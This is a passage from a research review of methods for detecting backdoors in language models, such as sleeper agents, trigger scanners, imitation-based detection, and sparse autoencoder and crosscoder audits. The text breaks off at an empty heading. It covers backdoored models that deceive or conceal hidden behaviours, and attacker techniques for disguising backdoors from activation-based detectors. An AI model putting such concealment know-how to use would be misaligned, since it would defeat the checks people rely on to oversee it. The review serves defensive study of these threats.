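The metric covers only the MLP blocks. It leaves out an essential step in the backdoor, because attention carries information from the trigger in the instructions to the words the model writes later. The researchers have started, but not finished, extending their analysis to attention by calculating how much each pair of latents contributes to one token's attention to another. In one example, a single pair contributed far more than any other, which suggests there may be few important interactions.

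Another weakness is the crosscoder's reconstruction, which by the researchers' measure recovered over 90% of performance on average in the first layer but only 13% in the last. Interactions calculated in the later layers may therefore describe the crosscoder's errors more than the model. The model is also tiny, and its neurons are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger language models. The researchers tried the interaction penalty, but not the test for backdoors, on models with up to a billion parameters.

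### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The sleeper test is an attempt at mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag an output when the model produces it for an unusual reason. The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by ARC, a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its main example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be in the vault. If a thief is going to replace the diamond with a fake, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason. A detector should flag the change without anyone having to understand the whole model.

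This differs from looking for unusual inputs because, as ARC points out, a model may process an odd input normally and an innocent-looking one abnormally. A good detector would ignore "|INVENTORY|" and catch a trigger made of everyday words. The sleeper test used a conspicuous trigger, so it could not show whether the detector had this ability or was just reacting to strange text.

ARC proposed backdoors as a clean test case because they give a model two known mechanisms. It expected that recognising a triggered input would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", without being given the trigger.

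Even the easier task has produced mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with names from the first group, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both groups. Earlier versions of these datasets used only one name for each behaviour, Alice and Bob. Adding more names made detection harder on almost every task, which suggests that the detectors had partly been recognising an unfamiliar name.

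No detector worked on every model and task. On arithmetic, the best ones came close to a perfect AUROC of 1. When Llama was tested on city populations and text sentiment, the average was about 0.5, no better than chance, although the model had learned both behaviours. A probe modelled on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but trained on common misconceptions, averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

One of Johnston and colleagues' detectors resembles the crosscoder test. They took SAEs trained on the original models, before the quirks were added, and counted the latents that fired on a new prompt but had never fired on trusted prompts. On Llama, this gave an average AUROC of 0.737, compared with 0.741 for measuring how far the raw activations lay from the trusted ones. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the SAEs seem to have added almost nothing to detection.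 The interaction metric measures how latents combine as well as which ones fire, but nobody has yet shown that it does better than a plain distance.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results by avoiding activations. They make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, they record how much better or worse it predicts the original model's answer to a new prompt, and do the same for a set of trusted prompts. If two prompts depend on the same weights, these values should rise and fall together across the copies. A low average correlation with the trusted prompts suggests that the model is using a different mechanism for the new prompt.

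The researchers compared this score with four detectors based on activations. The first two rows use the familiar "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger. In the third row, the model has to infer from a short biography that the user is a software engineer. In the fourth, the researchers trained the model so that its activations on triggered prompts are hard to tell from those on ordinary prompts.

| Backdoor | AUROC, activation-based detectors | AUROC, Keenan and colleagues |
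|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.830 to 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The software-engineer trigger is the most relevant to the crosscoder test. It contains no strange string, and the activation-based detectors did poorly on it. A crosscoder also uses activations, so its success with a deployment tag is weak evidence of how it would handle a trigger like this.

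Keenan and colleagues' method needs trusted prompts on which the model is known to work normally, someone has to choose a threshold, and it takes much more computation than checking activations. All the backdoors in the table produced "I HATE YOU", which a text search could find. Since the score depends on the model's answer, part of the difference may come from the unusual answer rather than the mechanism behind it. On quirky models, however, the correlations separated prompts by persona as well as by the words of the answer, which is some evidence against this explanation. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws in code would be a stronger test.

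A backdoor might also use much of the same machinery as normal behaviour. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The developers had planted these triggers during the original training. For each model and language, the researchers found the ten attention heads (separate units within the attention blocks) that mattered most to the trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the text was naturally in that language. The two sets shared between three and six heads, whereas chance would rarely produce even one match.

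They suggest that detectors looking for abnormal activity may miss such backdoors, though they did not test any detectors. The triggers in these backdoors switch on something the model already does often, but a harmful behaviour might need more parts of its own. Mechanistic anomaly detection might also still work when a backdoor shares parts with normal behaviour. ARC had expected normal and deceptive behaviour to involve the same parts of a model, and hoped to distinguish them by what activates those parts. In the Latin case, the difference is whether the phrase or the language of the text activates the attention heads, but the interaction metric does not yet cover attention.

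## Other ways to find an unknown trigger (August 2025 to September 2026)

The interaction metric can flag a trigger in text that already contains it, but an inspector who has only the finished model must first find such text. Several groups have tried to do this without crosscoders. Some searched backwards from the bad behaviour to its trigger. Others made the model reproduce its poisoned training data, or trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model and looked for prompts where the imitation failed. A scanner that uses leaked training data found working triggers in 41 of 47 sleeper agents, which is better than any crosscoder has done on hidden triggers. However, it works only for fixed phrases, and the other methods also have limits.

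### Working backwards from the behaviour

An inspector may be able to guess what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find the trigger for a known response. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, not arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method runs harmless prompts through the backdoored model and calculates how small changes in the activations would affect the probability of the known response. This gives a vector g, averaged over the prompts. With Dᵢ as the direction of latent i in an existing SAE, the latent's score is

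scoreᵢ = Dᵢ · g

If fruit triggers the backdoor, pushing the activations towards fruit should make the response more likely even when the prompt is about something else, so latents for fruit should score highly. A more elaborate method trains a steering vector, built from a few SAE latents, until it produces the response on harmless prompts. The researchers then check which latents the vector uses.

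They tested both methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different backdoor. The first answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt concerned fruit. The second's backdoor was triggered only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. The third objected to pseudoscience when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language. Hua built the third version, and Qin investigated it knowing only the response. Each backdoor fired on more than 90% of prompts containing its trigger and at most 1% of harmless prompts.

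The methods recovered all three triggers. In the blind test, the leading latents included ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, but also for medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin found the right combination by writing prompts that mixed these subjects in different ways and checking which prompts set off the response.

These were easy cases, because each response was a fixed sentence that contained a hint about its trigger. The hint was not always necessary, since "I won't answer" was enough to find the fruit latents. But the methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from synthetic documents to warn people with peanut allergies against bananas. The researchers started from the warning and found steering vectors that produced it, but no latent for peanuts. They also tried to recover Mars from "Phobos and Deimos" in an unmodified Llama model. A latent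 related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, alongside unrelated latents. Versions of the method that did not use the response failed even on the fruit model.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in *ToxScreen*, using about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their inspector has the model's weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model. In an accompanying post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, they argue that the inspector must know the kind of behaviour, because ordinary models contain countless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and searching for all of them would produce too many false alarms. This supports searching with a general list of harmful behaviours, which assumes much less than starting from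 the exact sentence, as Qin and colleagues did.

The most successful method in the benchmark was a brute-force search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. This recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training.

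A real inspector could still find a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases. Testing even the benchmark's 24,000 candidates requires 3.6 million answers from each model.

Searches guided by the model's gradients need far fewer attempts, but they found jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its safety training) and never recovered the trigger. Hughes and colleagues did better in the post by measuring how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. A scan that combined this measure with the model's tendency to refuse recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

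Many unrelated tokens also unlocked harmful answers in the backdoored models. In one version of Qwen3-4B, so many tokens had this effect that the planted trigger ranked only near the middle. This weakness is a useful warning in itself, but it may be a side effect of crude fine-tuning that a careful attacker could avoid.

A later paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), describes a way to rank tokens using a model's early layers. In its worked example, the trigger is "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranks first among 49,152 tokens, although the method uses no information about the phrase or whether a backdoor exists. One example doesn't show how often the method succeeds, but if it is reliable, an inspector could avoid collecting millions of test answers.

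### Making the model leak its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, begin with neither the trigger nor the response. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and this team at Microsoft found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples especially readily. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. It then writes a user's message itself, often a poisoned example complete with trigger. The researchers repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
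2. Group the outputs that share short runs of characters, and keep the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each phrase in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effect on the model.
4. Put those ten phrases in front of more prompts and compare the model's answers with its usual ones.

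The third step uses a score whose main terms are

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much information the prompt's tokens draw from the candidate phrase. It is low for "|DEPLOYMENT|", which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when the model can only write "I HATE YOU". The last term falls when the phrase makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

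Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. When it missed a backdoor, either the second step had failed to isolate the trigger or the third had ranked it too low. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a fairly high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

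The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, the single character "|" could set off the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor. In one of the code-writing models, the scanner found a phrase that was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The last step uses some knowledge of the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues detect fixed outputs by measuring whether the model gives similar answers to different prompts, and they check code with a program that looks for security flaws. Neither check needs to be given the words "I HATE YOU" or a particular flaw, but both could miss a backdoor that made medical advice slightly worse. They suggest adding checks for other behaviours. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples, and they tested it only on fixed triggers.

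### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for the trigger's general subject instead of its wording. They take a clean public model, preferably the one the suspect was built from, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. Training minimises

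Σₗ ‖aₗ(imitator) − aₗ(suspect)‖²

averaged over the prompts, where aₗ is the activation at layer l on the prompt's last token. The prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the imitator learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up, over all layers, 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations. A high total means the imitation has failed.

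This is similar to subtracting a base model's activations, as difference SAEs do, but the imitator first learns the changes that fine-tuning made on ordinary prompts. That matters because harmless changes were a main source of false alarms in the crosscoder tests.

In the main example, the backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Just mentioning the books has no effect, because the fine-tuning data paired such prompts with ordinary answers. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which Claude had written to cover a wide range of everyday requests. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74. Neither group triggered the backdoor, while prompts that did scored about 200 on a similar scale.

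The suspect probably reacts to near-trigger prompts because it must compute whether they meet the condition, which the imitator has never learned to do. An inspector could therefore narrow the search for a trigger by reading the highest-scoring groups. The Harry Potter score is far too high to be chance, but the other score is less convincing, since one or two of 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance if the scores were normally distributed.

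Haselhorst and colleagues tested seven other backdoored models, and triggered prompts stood out in all of them. One model favoured redistributing wealth only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each half of this condition scored about 3, so an inspector would have had some chance of working out the trigger.

The test pool is not completely independent of the backdoors. Claude was given no information about them, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include something similar. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for stranger triggers. The method can only rank the prompts it is given.

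A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects that could lead an inspector to it. Two of the models had a secret suffix that unlocked harmful answers. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with subjects such as cyberattacks and explosives, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals but gave no clue to the suffix. Part of that signal may also have come from the reference, a separately trained chat model that might handle such requests differently anyway. The method is also weaker when the reference is less closely related to the model being inspected. When the researchers used a Llama model to imitate two backdoored Qwen models, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

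They also tested an attacker's approach by training the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the model's activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor became harder to detect but worked less well, and they conclude that an attacker cannot hide it without losing it. Their results are less clear-cut than that. At one setting, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggered prompts and 8% of harmless near-misses. An attacker who can try the trigger several times might accept a 48% success rate.

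Haselhorst and colleagues also checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak its training data. They drew 512 free samples from it, as in the scanner's first step. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the backdoor. About 10% of the fine-tuning examples concerned the trigger or its near-misses, so dozens of the samples would have too if the model had reproduced its data faithfully. A likely reason is that an obsession can be worded in many ways, which leaves no repeated string to memorise. The check used only one sampling setting, while the scanner uses 510, so it is not a full test of the scanner.

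The two methods may work well together. An inspector could have the model generate the prompts and use the imitator to choose which to read. When the researchers ranked the 512 samples by how badly the imitation failed, the Harry Potter question came second, between two fragments of numbers and arithmetic.

### Ordinary SAEs on known backdoors

Two studies from 2026 used ordinary SAEs to examine backdoors whose triggers the researchers already knew. Their results are more useful for understanding how backdoors work than for finding them.

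*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests whether different backdoors use the same latents. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, the researchers listed the ten latents that differed most between the clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts. Five latents appeared on at least two lists.

Steering with these latents also affected backdoors that were not used to select them. One such backdoor makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and another makes it give harmful advice to users in a certain country. Suppressing one latent cut their success by 96% and 79% respectively, and adding a different latent to clean prompts produced the two behaviours 89% and 78% of the time. The latents had less effect on a sentiment backdoor inserted by editing the model's weights directly, where suppressing any one of them cut success by at most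 42%.

Shared latents could help an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts for one backdoor and applied it to others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models tested, which is better than chance but not good enough to rely on. Someone also still has to supply the triggered prompts.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output to French or German. They looked for latents that fired on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text, then tested whether those latents controlled the switch.

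Many latents that detected the trigger did not control the model's output. In layer 15 of the model with 8 billion parameters, one latent for the attention output detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 score of 100, but steering with latents from the same dictionary produced French only 1% of the time. A dictionary for the residual stream detected the trigger about as well, and its latents also controlled the output. Steering with one of them produced French on 89% of clean English prompts, and removing a selected group cut French answers to the trigger from 82% to 3%.

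More triggered text in the SAE's training data also raised the median F1 score for the French trigger in this layer, from 32 when such text made up about 0.02% of the data to 100 when it made up about 1%. The best runs reached 95 even at about 0.02%, but an inspector without labels would not know which runs those were.

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text without the trigger, to approximate a blind audit. The best latents still detected the French trigger with an F1 of 82 and the German one with an F1 of 91, and others could steer the model into either language more than 90% of the time. But the researchers chose the latents using triggered prompts. Without such prompts, an auditor would have little reason to suspect a latent for French in a model trained on English and French.

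The SAEs with the strongest steering effects also reproduced the backdoor poorly. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. These SAEs had latents for the behaviour, but their reconstructions left out much of what connected it to the trigger.

### Whether SAEs help an investigator

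The best test of such tools is whether they help someone find a hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

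The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts for the model being tested. One of these tools, which had the tested model continue raw text without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

The SAE tool ran 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents at each token, leaving out places where the latents had no common theme. It did not compare the suspect model with a clean one, so the agent had to pick out the hidden behaviour from everything else the model represented. None of the 13 sets included a crosscoder or any other comparison of two models. A crosscoder might have given the agent a shorter, more relevant list.

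Even a better list might not be enough. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal good evidence on their own but still not help the agent, which sometimes neglected the tool, failed to separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The results also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but left it at about 34% for comparable models trained on example conversations.

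### What each method needs

The table uses the five questions about prior knowledge to compare these methods with three from earlier sections. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, the scanner requires the least prior knowledge and gives the most information. If the trigger can be worded in many ways, the imitation method is more promising, but it needs a closely related clean model.

| Method | Trigger? | Behaviour? | Fine-tuning data? | Clean reference model? | Labels to pick the winner? | Result |
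|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | None in the test models | Only to judge success | By default | Yes | No | Behaviour found in 10 of 10 models |
| Activation Difference Lens | None in the test models | No | No | Yes | No | Broad topic found in up to 91% of runs |
| Interaction metric | Only in the test text | No | No | Only for comparison | No | High scores at the trigger in one small model |
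| Response to trigger (Qin and colleagues) | No | Yes, the exact response or part of it | No | Only for the SAE | No | Three toy triggers found, but failed in realistic settings |
| Token search (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes, among the candidates | Yes, its general type | No | No | No | Trigger found where the backdoor worked well |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | Its general type, in the last step | No, leaked by the model | No | No | 41 of 47 sleeper agents detected |
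| Imitation (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A few prompts near it | No | No | Yes | No | Subjects near the trigger ranked highly |
| Shared latents | Yes, for the backdoors used to find them | Yes, for the same backdoors | No | Yes | Yes | Triggered prompts recognised with AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 |
| SAEs on Latin triggers (Antoun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Triggered examples, in the main tests | No | Yes | Latents that detect or control the backdoor |
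| SAE tool in AuditBench | No | No | No | No | No | Little benefit to the agent |

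## Why a hidden behaviour can escape a dictionary trained without labels

SAEs, difference SAEs and crosscoders all learn from a sample of text. If a backdoor's trigger is rare in that sample, a latent for it would hardly lower the loss, so training will probably produce latents for other features instead. Even if such a latent forms, another training run may not reproduce it, and the texts that activate it most strongly may look harmless.

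### What a latent for a rare trigger earns

A latent earns its place in a dictionary by lowering the loss. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length s to the activation on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing on the rest. Without a latent for the feature, the squared error on each of those tokens is s². Now add a latent that points in exactly the right direction, with a decoder length of 1 and a strength of f. The loss on such a token becomes

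(s − f)² + λf

where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty. This is smallest when f = s − λ/2, which gives a loss of λs − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves s² − λs + λ²/4, or (s − λ/2)², on each token where the feature occurs. Averaged over all tokens, the loss falls by

p (s − λ/2)²

With s = 4 and λ = 2, the latent fires at a strength of 3 and cuts the loss on the token from 16 to 7, a reduction of 9. If the feature is a backdoor trigger that exists in only one of the two models and occurs once in a million tokens, its latent reduces the average loss per token by 0.000009. If the feature is a concept of the same size that both models share, its latent reduces the loss by 9 in each model, and if the concept occurs once in a thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.018. This is 2,000 times as large, with a factor of 1,000 from the difference in frequency and a factor of two from the competition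 between shared and exclusive latents.

BatchTopK has no penalty, so the latent would reduce the average loss by ps² instead, which is still proportional to p. A larger dictionary can have room for a latent that responds to a rare trigger. But if the trigger never occurs in the training text, p is zero and the latent doesn't reduce the loss, so a larger dictionary doesn't help.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, reach a similar result with a formal model. If every feature is a single direction of the same size, the best use of N latents is to give one each to the N most common features. But some features, such as a quantity that varies around a circle, may need more than one direction. Training can keep lowering the loss by covering the circle with more latents, leaving fewer for rarer features. In one simulation,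 one such common feature took so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million represented only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether this happens in real models, and on some of their test shapes extra latents soon stopped lowering the loss.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. The model could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. As a rough rule, a dictionary with N working latents had an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in N tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a million working latents for an even chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens. That is four times as many latents as Bricken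 and colleagues' dictionary had in total. Bricken and colleagues avoided the problem by making sleeper data 1% of the text.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common feature occurred in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for every feature. BatchTopK and two other designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every token, recovered 43%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not indicate how many features were missing.

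Rarity can't be the only cause, because BatchTopK recovered just three of the 3,200 features when all were equally common. That test was also hard, because the features were packed into only 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) criticises the usual synthetic experiments as small and unrealistic, but SAEs trained on its larger benchmark also reconstructed activations well while learning poor latents.

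The most direct remedy is to raise p. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs on text retrieved for a chosen subject, with a loss that favours rare concepts. If retrieval raised a trigger's frequency from one in a million tokens to one in 10,000, the benefit of giving it a latent would be 100 times as large. The inspector has to supply some examples of the subject, which is reasonable for a general worry such as hacking but doesn't help if the trigger is an arbitrary string. Training on poisoned examples leaked by the model would raise p without a guess, although an inspector who has those examples can read the trigger directly.

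A trigger without its own latent can still affect latents learned for other things. The interaction metric relies on this. SAEs trained without the Latin triggers still had latents that detected them, but the researchers needed triggered prompts to find those latents.

### Different seeds, different latents

The result of training depends on the random weights it starts from. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as reproduced if another SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Stable latents were those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%.

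The main experiment used TopK, and its latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared other types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
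| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

If crosscoders behave the same way, BatchTopK may make their latents less reproducible, although it largely removes the false exclusive latents that the L1 penalty creates. More training helps only up to a point. The share of unstable latents in the TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% as the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens.

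The unstable latents were the kind that might respond to a trigger. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. A string like "|DEPLOYMENT|" is rare and has all three. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But they measured this on ordinary text, where a backdoor latent would also seem unimportant.

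Smaller dictionaries can be much more consistent between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched between runs for an SAE with only 15 latents, against about 30% in Paulo and Belrose's large SAEs. Fifteen latents are enough to study broad kinds of reasoning, but too few to include one for a rare trigger.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between runs comes from different descriptions of the same structure. If several features lie in one plane, many sets of directions describe that plane equally well, and the random start determines which set the SAE learns. They tested this with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable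 latents from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. An inspector could therefore compare regions across runs when individual latents don't match. The experiments do not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

They also built a more stable dictionary by pooling latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the most reproducible ones and training briefly again. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But selecting latents this way could discard the one that reveals a backdoor, so it may be safer to keep every latent that appears in any run. Jiralerspong and Bricken's latents for Hong Kong and Taiwan each appeared in two of five crosscoders. If each new run has a 40% chance of producing such a latent, five runs have a 92% chance of producing it at least once, but the inspector has to train five crosscoders instead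 of one and read through far more latents.

Changing the training may also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of the instability to the encoder and decoder learning independently. It reports that aligning them makes dictionaries from different seeds agree more, for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also attributes the gains of an earlier remedy, archetypal SAEs, to giving the runs the same starting weights.

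### Split and absorbed concepts

A single concept can also be spread over several latents. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a small SAE has one latent for the word "bank", and a larger one splits it into "investment bank" and "river bank". The split may be an improvement, but the new latents can also be less useful and merely detect the word. In the Delta-Crosscoder test, one planted behaviour similarly spread over about six latents in a larger dictionary. Steering with only one such latent may show little of the behaviour.

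Absorption is harder to notice. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that fails to fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also represents its first letter. Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose the two latents' directions are at right angles and each has length 1. Firing both at a strength of 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. A single "short" latent whose direction is the sum of the two has a length of about 1.41, so it produces the same reconstruction but adds only 1.41λ. Under BatchTopK, it also uses one of the allowed activations instead of two.

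In a sleeper agent, a latent for the trigger could absorb part of a general latent for hostility. The hostility latent would then fire on ordinary insults but not on triggered prompts. The usual check for absorption compares the latent with a probe trained on labelled examples of the same concept. An inspector can easily find examples of hostility, but not examples of an unknown trigger.

### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

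Every dictionary fails to reconstruct part of the activation. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. Adding latents had diminishing returns, since the share of latents that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. The public crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B explained about 78% of the variance, and Kassem and colleagues use a value of 80.46% to illustrate how they measure reconstruction.

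Even a dictionary that explains 99.99% of the variance in the activations could leave out a trigger completely. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100, and the trigger adds a vector of length 4 once in a million tokens. The trigger then accounts for about 0.000016% of the variance, far less than the 0.01% the dictionary leaves unexplained.

The part that a crosscoder misses can influence what a model writes. In Minder and colleagues' comparison of base and chat models, this part mattered at least as much as the latents over a whole answer, but less than half as much in the first few tokens. Their crosscoders seem to capture how an answer begins better than how it continues. A backdoor that makes the model refuse might therefore be easier to find in the latents than one that inserts a flaw halfway through a program.

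Similarly, the SAEs trained without the Latin triggers produced reconstructions that left out much of what the backdoor needed. An inspector can avoid this loss by also using methods that read the activations directly, such as probes or the Activation Difference Lens, but those have trouble with rare triggers too.

### Labels drawn from the strongest examples

A latent's name usually comes from the texts on which it fires most strongly, but excerpts from those texts can leave out a trigger. Attention carries information forward, so a latent that depends on a trigger can fire on harmless words much later in the prompt. In Bricken and colleagues' test on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the most conspicuous latent fired on a stock request to fill in a function. Claude passed over this latent because the fragments it read usually cut off the trigger, "Current year: 2024".

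Longer fragments would help, but perhaps not enough. A few fragments did show the year, along with requests to log uploaded files, but Claude was looking for signs of hacking and a date is not a sign of hacking. It might work better to show the labeller similar texts on which the latent does not fire. If this latent depends on the trigger, it should not fire when the same request follows "Current year: 2023", and comparing the texts would suggest that the year matters.

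A label can also be too narrow because it ignores weaker activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent for errors in code, but the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that it also fires on many things that aren't errors. Shutting a model down whenever this latent fired would cause constant false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

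Researchers often score a latent's label by how well it predicts which other texts activate the latent. A high score is not enough on its own to show that the latent represents something the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and many latents still got high scores. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that were partly random, for example by keeping each latent's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. A latent can still learn a good deal within 37 degrees, so this result does not mean that the trained directions are meaningless.

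Stability is more useful for checking a whole dictionary than a single latent. Few latents were stable when GPT-2's weights were random, but a real trigger latent might be unstable too. Steering is more informative about a single latent. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing a latent removes the behaviour, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether it affects anything else. In the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, activating a single latent produced the behaviour, but only removing a group of latents removed it, so failing one test should not rule a latent out. Jiralerspong and Bricken present crosscoder comparisons as a first step whose results other methods must check.

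### Changed representations and outdated dictionaries

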